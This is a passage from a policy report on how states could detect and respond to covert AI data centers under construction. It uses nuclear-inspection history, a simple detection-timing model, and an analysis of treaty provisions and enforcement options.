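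The centrifuge bases, pipes and electrical cabinets were in place but not yet connected, so inspectors could see the plant's intended capacity before it could enrich uranium.

Repeated checks can also catch changes at known sites. In 2002 inspectors visiting a uranium-processing plant at Esfahan noticed that Iran had extended one production line so that it could make uranium metal. They asked for updated design information and received it the next year. Crisis Group reports a later case at Fordow, where the IAEA found that Iran had made a substantial change affecting the production of highly enriched uranium without telling the agency first.

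This method works only at a site that inspectors know about and can enter. Inspectors found the extra line at Esfahan because Iran had declared that plant in 2000, when Natanz was still secret.

### What counts as detecting in time

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, summarizes the IAEA's central task as detecting, in a timely way, any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could turn the material into a weapon, so the deadline depends on the material. The IAEA's traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which need little further work. It is three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for natural or slightly enriched uranium.

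The same reasoning for AI would start with how long a cheater needs to get from chips to a finished model. At a large declared cluster, that can take a month or less, so yearly visits would be far too rare. If the data center is unfinished, the cheater also needs time to complete construction before training.

Timely detection also explains why finding Al Kibar so late was less disastrous than the figure of 95% suggests. After starting the reactor, Syria would still have had to run it, extract plutonium from the fuel and make a weapon. A completed data center leaves much less time to respond, because its chips can begin the forbidden run immediately.

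### Why the comparison may mislead

These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because they include only sites that were found. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) reports that an enrichment plant near the North Korean capital, in a town known for its steelworks, had operated for more than a decade, possibly 15 years, before the public learned of it. American intelligence knew about the plant, but the date it found out is not public. Analysts have also suspected a second North Korean site, at Kusong, since the mid-2010s. The Korea Times (2026) notes that neither Seoul nor Washington had officially recognized it by April 2026, when a South Korean official named it in public and the United States cut back intelligence sharing in protest.

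Weapons sites also tend to look less like ordinary industry than data centers do. The Krasnoyarsk radar had two buildings about ten stories tall with sloping faces, and Natanz began as two enormous holes in the ground. Al Kibar and Fordow are better guides to a hidden data center, because Al Kibar looked like a plain industrial building and Fordow looked like many existing tunnels. The public record also shows that outsiders identified these two at the latest stage of construction. But a large data center's power and cooling equipment could make it easier to recognize near the end of construction than Al Kibar was.

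Data centers differ from these sites most in how quickly they can be built. The Syrian reactor took about six years to build and the Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken about as long, but a determined state might build a large data center in about a year. It is unclear whether a data center would be found and identified after the same share of its construction period as the sites in the table, or after the same number of months. If the number of months is the same, the two years it took for Krasnoyarsk would be longer than the data center's whole construction period. "How much warning does the construction phase buy?" covers both possibilities.

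Better satellites should shorten the search. In 2002 analysts looking for Natanz had to find it on maps in the Library of Congress, fax an order form and wait weeks for the images to arrive on a CD, according to the Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show*. Korda says that some companies can now photograph the whole globe every day at 50-centimeter resolution. Daily images like these would have revealed the start of work at Krasnoyarsk and filled the gap in the archive at Al Kibar. They would have helped less at Fordow, where analysts already had pictures of the tunnels but did not know what the tunnels were for.

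## How much warning does the construction phase buy?

If a data center takes 18 months to build, watching its construction might give other states about an even chance of stopping a three-month covert training run before it ends. The chance falls to about one in seven if the site takes six months to build, and to zero if it already exists. These figures come from a simple illustrative model made for this report. Nobody has measured the detection rates it uses, so it is better for comparing situations than for predicting what would happen.

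### A simple model of warning time

The model uses five quantities:

- **B** is the build time, in months.
- **R** is the run time, in months.
- **A** is the response time, the months from good evidence until the violation actually stops.
- **c** is the monthly detection rate during the build. At c = 0.05, states that have no good evidence yet have about a 5% chance of getting it in the next month.
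- **r** is the monthly detection rate during the run.

The run ends B + R months after construction starts. Stopping it takes A months, so the evidence is useful only if it arrives within the first

U = B + R − A

months. The chance of getting it in time depends on where that deadline falls:

- If U is zero or less, the chance is nil.
- If U is at most B, the deadline falls during construction and the chance is 1 − e^(−cU).
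- If U is larger than B, the deadline falls during the run and the chance is 1 − e^(−cB − r(U − B)).

The table assumes a detection rate of 0.05 during construction, a three-month run and a six-month response.

| Build time | Useful time | Chance of a finding in time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15 months | 53% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 36% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 14% |
| 4 months, as in Memphis | 1 month | 5% |
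| None, existing site | None | 0% |

None of these results depends on r. Evidence from the run can help only if U is larger than B or, equivalently, R is larger than A. If the response takes six months and the run takes three, a state that notices the run on its first day is still three months too late, so better sensors can't solve the problem.

Watching the run becomes useful if the run is longer or the response is faster. A year-long run at an existing site leaves six months in which detection would come early enough to act on, and at a detection rate of 0.05 per month, the chance of detecting the run in that time is 26%. At a declared data center where inspectors can have the power cut within days, even a three-month run leaves plenty of time to respond. In the model, watching construction is therefore the better option mainly for undeclared sites, where other states first have to get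 access or apply pressure.

### Faster detection or a faster response?

The next table varies the detection rate and the response time, again for a three-month run.

| Build time | Monthly detection rate | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.025 | 36% | 31% | 20% |
| 18 months | 0.05 | 59% | 53% | 36% |
| 18 months | 0.10 | 83% | 78% | 59% |
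| 6 months | 0.025 | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 26% | 14% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 45% | 26% | 0% |

For the 18-month build, doubling the detection rate helps more than halving the response time. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the chance of detecting the project in time to respond from 53% to 78%, while cutting the response time from six months to three increases it only to 59%. For the six-month build, either change raises the chance from 14% to 26%. For shorter builds, halving the response time helps more. In the four-month case, it raises the chance from 5% to 18%, while doubling the detection rate raises it only to 10%.

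Even perfect satellite detection cannot help other states stop a covert training run if they take longer to respond than it takes to build the data center and train the model.

Six months may be too hopeful for a response that relies on diplomacy. At Kumchang-ri, it took nine months just to get inspectors into the tunnels. A nine-month response reduces the chance for an 18-month build to 45%. The Soviet Union kept working on the Krasnoyarsk radar for at least four years after the United States found it, and a delay like that would leave no useful time for any data center. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor about five months after American officials had identified it, but by bombing it. (For faster options, see "What rules would let states act on an unfinished site?")

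### When during the build does the evidence arrive?

A site is easier to identify in satellite images late in construction, because the most revealing equipment usually appears in the last five months of an 18-month build. In the model, however, a site is equally easy to identify in every month.

Suppose the detection rate is four times as high in those last five months as before, with the average over the whole build still 0.05. The chance of a finding in time falls from 53% to 44%, because three of the five most revealing months come after the month-15 deadline. Early evidence, such as a missing batch of chips or an informant among the engineers, is therefore more useful than an equally reliable image of a finished roof.

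Past cases give a rough idea of how early outsiders might identify a site, but the estimate depends on how one applies them to faster projects. For a 12-month build, evidence has to arrive by month nine, 75% of the way through construction. If outsiders find data centers after the same share of construction as they found the nuclear and radar sites, the timing at Krasnoyarsk, Natanz and Fordow would be early enough, and only the timing at Al Kibar would be too late.

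If a covert data center took 12 months to build and as long to discover as any of these cases, it would not be found before its training run began. The quickest discovery was Natanz, which became public about 13 months after construction began. By then, the data center would be a month into its run.

The truth probably lies between the two. Satellites can see more as the building progresses, so they can detect a faster project sooner. But recruiting an informant or tracing a network of suppliers takes about the same time no matter how fast the builders work.

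### Fewer chips for longer

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes a month on 96,000 H100s or a year on 7,900. The smaller site is less noticeable, but others have more time to find it before the run ends.

Suppose the larger site takes 18 months to build and the smaller one takes ten. If a response takes six months, there are 13 months in which a finding would come early enough at the larger site, and 16 at the smaller one. At a constant detection rate of 0.05 per month, the chance of a finding in time is 48% for the larger site and 55% for the smaller.

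But the smaller site would be the safer choice if it were at least about a fifth harder to find in any given month. It probably is, because it draws a twelfth of the power and is near the size at which satellites start to miss data centers. The extra exposure from a long run seems unlikely to outweigh the advantage of a smaller building.

The need for experiments more clearly makes the cheat easier to catch, because a program that does all its research on the secret cluster might use it for ten months instead of three. If r is also 0.05, the chance of stopping the program before it finishes rises from 53% to 67% for an 18-month build, and from zero to 18% for an existing site.

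### False alarms

So far the model includes only the covert site. The other states also have to distinguish it from the far more numerous lawful sites.

Suppose there is one covert site among 500 lawful ones, a number within Pilz and Heim's range for data centers above 10 megawatts. A test that always flags the covert site and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones would flag 26 sites, 25 of them lawful. A flagged site would have only about a 4% chance of being the covert one.

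The 4% figure applies only if a covert site exists. If the chance of that is one in ten, the chance that a flagged site is covert falls to about 0.4%.

Inspecting all 26 sites might be affordable, but a treaty may not allow it. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States wanted seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. If inspectors chose among the 26 sites at random, they would have a 27% chance of finding the covert one within a year with seven visits, and a 12% chance with three. At seven visits a year, they would need almost four years to inspect every site.

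An article in War on the Rocks points out that neither side had derived its number from seismology. Each side's number was a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty its government should accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

### What a second source adds

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Each piece of evidence changes the odds by

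new odds = old odds × (share of covert sites flagged ÷ share of lawful sites flagged)

The odds that a site is covert start at 1 to 500. A flag from the first test multiplies them by 20, to 1 to 25. A flag from a second, equally good and fully independent test multiplies them by 20 again, to 1 to 1.25, which is a 44% chance that the site is covert. A flag from a third such test would raise that chance to 94%.

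Two tests are independent if a lawful site wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other lawful site to be wrongly flagged by the second. Two signs from the same satellite image are rarely independent. An ordinary data center has both cooling towers and a substation, so seeing the substation as well as the towers adds little evidence. If the second test flags half of the lawful sites that the first one flagged, the chance that a flagged site is covert rises only from 4% to 7%.

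Chip records and informants' tips complement satellite images well because their errors have different causes. For example, a clerical mistake in a chip registry doesn't depend on what a warehouse looks like from above. But tips can share errors with each other, since two that appear separate may come from the same person.

Another reason Koopmanschap and Barten give for combining independent methods is that one may find a site that the others miss. To get this benefit, analysts have to follow up a flag from *either* source, but to reduce false alarms they have to require a flag from *both*. If two sources each have a monthly detection rate of 0.05, following up either one raises the chance of detecting an 18-month build from 53% to 78%. But if each also flags 5% of lawful sites, analysts have to investigate about 49 innocent sites instead of 25.

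Requiring both sources also lowers the chance of a confirmed finding in time. If the second source confirms only 60% of real violations, that chance falls from 53% to 32%. States could reduce that loss by letting one source justify a closer look or a request for information, and keeping stronger measures for sites where a second source confirms the finding.

The number of lawful sites also depends on the agreement. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the monitoring tools aren't ready. With most lawful sites shut down, a large building full of hot computers would be much more suspicious, so a covert run would be easier to detect. A six-month response would still be too slow to stop a three-month run.

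### The AI Futures Project's model of covert projects

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published a more ambitious model called *AI 2040*. It describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. *AI 2040* presents its main path, Plan A, mainly as a recommendation, not a prediction.

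The model is in a supplement called *Covert AI Projects*. According to Timewell, Brendan Halstead led this part of the work, and the authors were still revising their supplements in late September, so the numbers may differ between versions.

The supplement estimates how much computing power China could hide, not whether others would find a building in time. It assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

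The scenario includes a smaller covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development.

The low estimates depend on tracking nearly every chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in very large data centers, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

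Outside researchers fall well short of accounting for 98.5% of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for chips are about 5% of the total they used, and Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling to China is about 3% of a similar total. Governments with access to company records should do better. The existing gap will also matter less as production grows, since the smuggled chips would make up only about 0.3% of the 200 million in the scenario. Reaching 98.5% would still require China to open its own chip factories and sales records, so the estimate depends on China's cooperation.

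The middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents doesn't account for the chance that someone detects the project later. In online discussion of the scenario, its authors argued that others would very likely detect a project of the size they describe, though they were less sure about the early years. In the scenario, confidence that no covert project exists is very high by 2040, because by then people have reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI systems without exposing their secrets.

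### How the two models compare

A project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would probably need a visible building. Its computing equipment would draw about 100 megawatts at the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI projects for the newest building at Google's Omaha site in 2028. The site in the 18-month timeline is the same size, and the simple model gives it a 53% chance of a finding in time.

Construction gives less warning if it starts before the deal, as it does in the supplement. If China begins an 18-month build a year before the deal and other states start looking only when it takes effect, they miss the first 12 months, and the chance of detection falls to 14%, the same as for a six-month build. A one-year build would be finished on the day of the deal, so watching construction would help only if states began before they signed.

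The larger disagreement is over what counts as failure. In the simple model, the other states fail if the forbidden run finishes. By that standard, 500,000 H100-equivalents are enough to break every proposed limit on training, since at 40% of peak speed they would complete 10^26 FLOP in six days and 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

The AI Futures Project is concerned with whether the covert project could catch up with everyone else. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions that appeared the day after the scenario, estimates that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research) would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, the covert project has about 1/200 of the computing power that the rest of the world uses for research. If Larsen's ratio held across that whole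 gap, the covert project would advance about 60 times more slowly. Nobody has tested whether it does, and even if it does, the 80% range implies a slowdown of anywhere from 18 to 120 times.

The two standards suit different agreements. Plan A lets lawful AI projects keep growing, so a hidden cluster falls further behind each year. Under an agreement that stops large training runs, the same cluster could produce the world's most capable model. Early detection therefore matters more under a ban than under Plan A.

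### Doubts about the AI Futures Project's estimates

Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more research could improve the analysis a lot. One open question is whether governments or companies could do something soon that would make covert projects much less viable. Another is how much a lack of computing power slows AI progress, which is uncertain mostly because it is unclear how fast software is improving today.

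Critics have focused on the assumption that a small cluster is weak. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers may well discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Plan A makes AI research public, so a covert project would get the algorithm too. The authors replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. They designed the plan so that AI would advance mainly through added computing power, because chips don't spread to covert projects the way algorithms do. Another reader was less worried about small clusters because most algorithmic progress seems to depend on large-scale computing.

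The LessWrong user backslashN raised a related objection in response to Anthropic's figures on the size of its training runs. Plan A assumes that publishing better algorithms is safe because every cluster that could use them is monitored. backslashN suggests that if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a very capable model, unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous or could soon become so. The covert project in the scenario could complete a run of that size every week, so it might produce a dangerous model even while progressing more slowly than the rest of the world.

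Larsen also mentions an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the computing power that builds up under Plan A "dry tinder". The deal lets countries install huge numbers of chips but restricts how they use them. If the deal broke down, the chips' owners could quickly switch them to the forbidden research. In the simple model, this is the case of an existing site, where B is zero. Larsen says a version of the plan that limited chips more and algorithms less would address the problem and be easier to enforce.

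### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model is too harsh in treating a finding after the run as worthless, because stopping the cluster would still limit how much work copies of the secret model could do. Suppose the cluster stays in use for a year after a three-month run, and the other states want to shut it down before that year ends. At a detection rate of 0.05 throughout, their chance of doing so is 74% for an 18-month build and 36% for an existing site. Even if they succeed, they might be too late to recover the model.

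The model also leaves out the possibility that a state decides not to try. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post about verification, applies a rule from cryptography for adversaries who want to stay hidden. The prospect of detection deters cheating when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. With a 53% chance of detection, the penalty has to be about twice the gain, and with a 14% chance it has to be about seven times the gain. If there is no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

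False alarms weaken deterrence. If 96% of flagged sites are legitimate and other states impose penalties based on a flag alone, a state that obeys the agreement may be penalized almost as often as one that breaks it. Confirming the evidence with a second source therefore preserves deterrence and protects states that comply.

Deterrence can also push a cheating state toward another method. The model fixes the detection rate and build time, but a real state affects both by choosing where to put its chips. A state facing a 53% risk of detection at a new site that takes 18 months to build might give up, or it might convert a factory in four months at a 5% risk. Unless other states can also monitor existing buildings and declared data centers, deterrence depends on the chance of detecting the cheating state's best remaining option.

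## What rules would let states act on an unfinished site?

If an agreement forbids only training, a half-built data center doesn't violate it, whatever the site's size or intended use. Other states could photograph every stage of construction and still have no violation to cite until training began. To let states act under the agreement before then, negotiators have to make something about the unfinished site a violation.

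### Three rules that would close the gap

An agreement could require states to declare any large data center once someone decides to build it. It could also ban deliveries of AI chips to unregistered sites and give inspectors the right to visit a suspect site before chips arrive.

| Rule | Violation | Evidence | What an honest builder must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | A large data center is going up and the register doesn't list it | Images, equipment orders or witnesses, compared with the register | Location, planned power, schedule, owner and main customer |
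| Ban on deliveries | Someone sends chips to an unregistered site | Chip registry, shipping records, a failed chip count | Number and type of chips, delivery dates |
| Early inspection | The state refuses or obstructs a visit | The refusal itself | The inside of the building, its power and cooling plans |

The duty to declare matters most because states can enforce it without proving that the owner intends a forbidden run. Modified Code 3.1 works the same way for nuclear plants.

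Negotiators would have to decide how large a site must be before the duty applies. Power is a better measure than chips, since a builder has to settle the power supply early but can change the chips until late in the project. A threshold of 10 megawatts would roughly match the size below which satellites start to miss data centers. The threshold would have to fall over time, because each new generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity.

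The rules would also have to define when a decision to build has been made. Many projects never get past an announcement, so a duty to register at that point would fill the register with sites that may never exist. A better trigger might be the first order for a large transformer or generator or the first clearing of ground, whichever comes earlier.

A cheating state could still claim that the building is a warehouse, and images might not disprove it for the first year. A rule could require states to declare every new building with a power supply above, say, 50 megawatts, whatever its purpose. Few warehouses need that much power. A cheating state would then have to make a false declaration, which inspectors could check, but operators of new smelters and chemical plants would have to file declarations too.

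The ban on deliveries has a precedent in Blue Lantern, an American program for checking arms exports. Wasil and colleagues describe how officials check the buyer before granting a license, before the goods leave and after they arrive. A chip supplier could likewise confirm that the delivery address is on the register before shipping. The ban wouldn't stop a state from filling a hall with chips from its own untracked factories.

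The register should also name each site's user, who may be in another country. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

An early inspection can show only that a hall is empty that day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a more lasting check for working data centers, in which both sides watch the fence and the gates so that nobody can remove chips. At an unfinished site, the same arrangement would reveal chips coming in. Inspectors did something similar at missile factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Servers are much smaller than missiles, and trucks visit a construction site all day, so inspectors would have far more to search.

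### What existing proposals provide

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the proposals. It contains a version of the last two rules but no duty to declare a site under construction.

| Article | Provision | Effect on an unfinished site |
|---|---|---|
| II | "AI hardware" includes power supplies and cooling equipment | An order to give up hardware could apply before chips arrive |
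| V | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents may exist only in declared facilities; states give 14 days' notice before moving chips | A builder can finish the whole building before declaring it |
| VI | Inspectors follow new chips until someone installs them in a declared facility | Works as a ban on deliveries |
| VII | Inspectors monitor chip use at declared facilities, with less access at sensitive ones | None until chips arrive |
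| X | States may not deliberately hide things from satellites; insiders may report planned violations; inspectors may visit suspect sites | Covers concealment, tips and inspections |
| XI | A state must acknowledge a query in 36 hours and answer it in five days | Any party can ask about a site |
| XII | Sanctions, then seizure, sabotage or military action | Applies if forbidden activity is under way or imminent |
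| XV | A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving | Lasts about as long as a fast build |

Article V requires 14 days' notice, much less than even the 180 days in the old nuclear rule. On the 18-month schedule for a 100-megawatt site, other states might first hear of the project more than a year after work began.

States might be able to close this gap without a new treaty. The agreement's technical body can propose changes to the safeguards that carry out Article V, and it could try to add a requirement to give notice of construction. A member of the Executive Council could veto the change or argue that a duty this large requires a formal amendment.

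Article X could help stop states from hiding construction under domes or other covers, but it bans only concealment that impedes compliance checks. A state could argue that an empty building has nothing to do with compliance. A duty to declare construction would remove that argument.

A larger weakness of the inspection rules is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory, because the Executive Council must agree by consensus and they are its first members. A rule that let an inspection go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it would remove this veto. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, but it must also approve the inspectors.

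The withdrawal rule is better suited to construction. During the 12-month notice period, a departing state must remove its chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If the notice period were only 90 days, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state could build most of a data center while still a member and leave shortly before the chips arrived.

The other proposals say less about unfinished sites:

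- Wasil and colleagues would make it a violation to build a data center that exceeds agreed limits on size, form or location. They leave the response to later work, and suggest only that it should be proportionate, with a weaker response to small-scale chip smuggling than to an illegal training run. An undeclared building without chips would presumably fall somewhere between.
- Baker and colleagues include the search for hidden data centers among the goals of verification. They note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, and that other states could presume it conceals something worse, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.
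- IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. Its reason is that governments may want a deal before the technical monitoring tools are ready. It compares this to the way the agencies track nuclear material and support the IAEA's investigations.

IFP's recommendation would help a state detect a site but would not give the state the right to act on what it found. Intelligence agencies can work without a treaty, but a state can complain about an unfinished building only if the building breaks a rule.

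### A dispute from signal to response

The table gives rough estimates for a dispute over a suspicious site, both with a cooperative state and with one that stalls. The short query and inspection times follow the deadlines in the draft agreement, and the rest are guesses informed by past disputes.

| Step | Cooperative state | State that stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: analysts look for a second source | 1 month | 3 months |
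| Query and answer | 1 week | 1 month |
| Inspection request | 1 week | 1 month |
| Refusal or delay | None | 5 months |
| Inspection and finding | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Response takes effect | 1 month | 6 months |
| Total | About 3 months | 18 months |

The slow case isn't especially pessimistic. It allows seven months from the query to the visit, while Kumchang-ri took nine. It also assumes that sanctions or other pressure work within six months, far sooner than they did at Krasnoyarsk.

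The next table compares these totals with the time left before the chips can start.

| First signal | Time left | Cooperative state | State that stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground clearing, month 2 of 18 | 16 months | 13 months to spare | 2 months late |
| Cooling equipment, month 14 of 18 | 4 months | 1 month to spare | 14 months late |
| Converted building, month 1 of 4 | 3 months | Just in time | 15 months late |

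A state can therefore stall until construction is finished, even if others notice the cleared ground almost at once. With detection that early, the response would still arrive before a three-month training run ended, but in the other two cases it would arrive long after.

Most of the delay comes after the query, so the most useful additional rule would be a freeze. Once queried, the state would have to stop work at the site and keep chips out until inspectors had visited. A cheating state would then gain nothing by stalling, and an honest one could end the freeze within days by letting inspectors in. If work continued, satellite images could give other states proof of a violation without anyone entering the building.

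The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such freeze. It lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it between the call for an inspection and the visit. That makes sense for a working data center, whose owner might try to remove chips. At an unfinished site, officials would also need to search whatever goes in.

Declaring a violation is another obstacle, because the Council needs consensus to do so and the accused state may have a veto. Treating a refused inspection as a violation would help only if the rule applied automatically. Under Article XII, however, a state may act alone on "credible evidence". In a dispute between the United States and China, the draft therefore offers few options between asking questions and imposing penalties unilaterally.

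### Responses that work only before completion

Before a site is complete, other states can deny it things it still needs. The draft agreement lists trade restrictions among the first responses, and three kinds of supply seem most useful:

- **Chips** usually arrive last, so suppliers can withhold them until late in the project. This works against a state that depends on imports, but much less against one with its own chip factories or a hidden stockpile.
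- **Transformers and generators** take so long to replace that losing an order could delay a site by a year or more. The chance to withhold them ends at delivery, which on the 18-month schedule comes around month 13 or 14, about when the site becomes recognizable from above.
- **A grid connection** is under the control of the state where the site stands. That state can use it to stop a company that breaks the rules, but other governments can't use it to stop the state.

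These measures would affect China and the United States differently. China makes its own transformers and some of its own AI chips, while American developers already buy some heavy electrical equipment from China. China might therefore find it easier to slow an American project by restricting transformer supplies than the United States would to slow a Chinese one.

An accused state can back down more easily while the site is unfinished, because it has not yet installed the chips, the most expensive part, and can still use the building for lawful work. Other states could offer to accept a late declaration in return for joint monitoring at the gates. Once a covert training run has finished, other states have much less to bargain over, because the accused state already has the model.

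### The debate over sabotage and strikes

Some writers expect states to use force even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone. They conclude, according to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that states will stop such a project with cyberattacks on its data centers, or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

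CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former American official Jacob Stokes, recommends that Washington run a practice scenario on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage its rival's systems, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The recommendation to rehearse the decision is much more cautious than Wilkins's headline suggests.

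Data centers are vulnerable to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged the buildings of three Amazon data centers in the Middle East and cut their power on March 1, 2026. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

Scher and colleagues include force in their draft because they think deterrence works better when states know what will follow a violation. They would allow it only as a last resort, except in emergencies. The attacker would have to name its targets publicly, say what would end the attack, and stop once the threat was gone. Other parties would agree not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

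Attacking an unfinished site is harder to justify because the draft bases its right to attack on self-defense and requires forbidden activity to be under way or imminent. A building that needs another year of work is hard to describe as an imminent threat. If states had a duty to declare such sites, an undeclared one would already be a violation, but a missing declaration is a weak reason for bombing it.

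The attacker could also be wrong about the site. If the United States had bombed Kumchang-ri, it would have risked a war over empty tunnels. The evidence about a data center is weakest early in construction, when a strike would come furthest ahead of any training.

Even a successful strike might achieve little. If the chips are still in a warehouse, the attack destroys only concrete, cooling equipment and transformers. A state with spare equipment could convert another building, perhaps underground, in four to six months. Cyberattacks have even fewer targets because an unfinished site has few working computers, though an attacker might corrupt equipment before delivery.

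CNAS also gives reasons for restraint. Stokes argues that building AGI first would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power. He adds that the arrival of AGI might not be sudden or observable, which would make it hard to choose when to intervene. Construction is a clearer trigger, but it comes much earlier than the danger that is supposed to justify an attack. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make a hasty strike less likely but also slow the response.

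### What the rules would cost

Under the draft agreement, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. If the agreement also covered construction, each country would learn the coordinates and power supply of the other's future data centers, which could serve as a list of targets. This would add little for large commercial sites, which anyone can already find, but it could reveal a great deal about a military site.

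Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, but they concede that other states might see this as unfair. Inspections during construction have an advantage because a building without chips contains no models or data to steal. The owner may still worry that foreign inspectors will study its security systems or plant listening devices.

**Burdens on lawful builders.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies and governments will put almost $1 trillion into data centers in 2026, including about $670 billion from America's biggest technology companies. Filling in a declaration would cost very little by comparison, and builders already give much of the same information to permit offices. Waiting for approval could cost far more, so builders should have to give notice but not get permission. Early notice can also save them money, because they can design the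 site with the cameras and guarded gates that inspectors will later want.

Many companies consider the customer's name their most sensitive information, and they now protect it with shell companies and non-disclosure agreements. An inspectorate could keep the name from the public, but not from a rival government that receives every file.

The draft agreement allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, far more than either side proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks. If a country had 26 suspect sites and inspectors chose among them at random, 20 visits would give them a 77% chance of reaching the covert one within a year. But an empty hall needs repeated visits. Visiting every three months during an 18-month build would take six inspections per site, so 20 inspections would cover only about three sites a year. Monitoring the gates would free inspections for use at other sites.

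A construction freeze would make mistaken suspicions more harmful by delaying legitimate projects. A state could also abuse freezes by sending queries about a rival's commercial projects just to delay them. Negotiators could limit the number of freezes each year, or make the accuser pay for the delay if the suspicion was wrong.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside staff at known labs and data centers, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. According to the paper, such checks could make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. Moving these inspectors to unfinished buildings would be a mistake if it left a large declared cluster unwatched, since the largest could complete a forbidden run within weeks. But intelligence agencies and image analysts would do much of the search for construction,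 so the two tasks would compete for inspectors mainly when a suspect site needs a visit from someone who can recognize a data center before its chips arrive.
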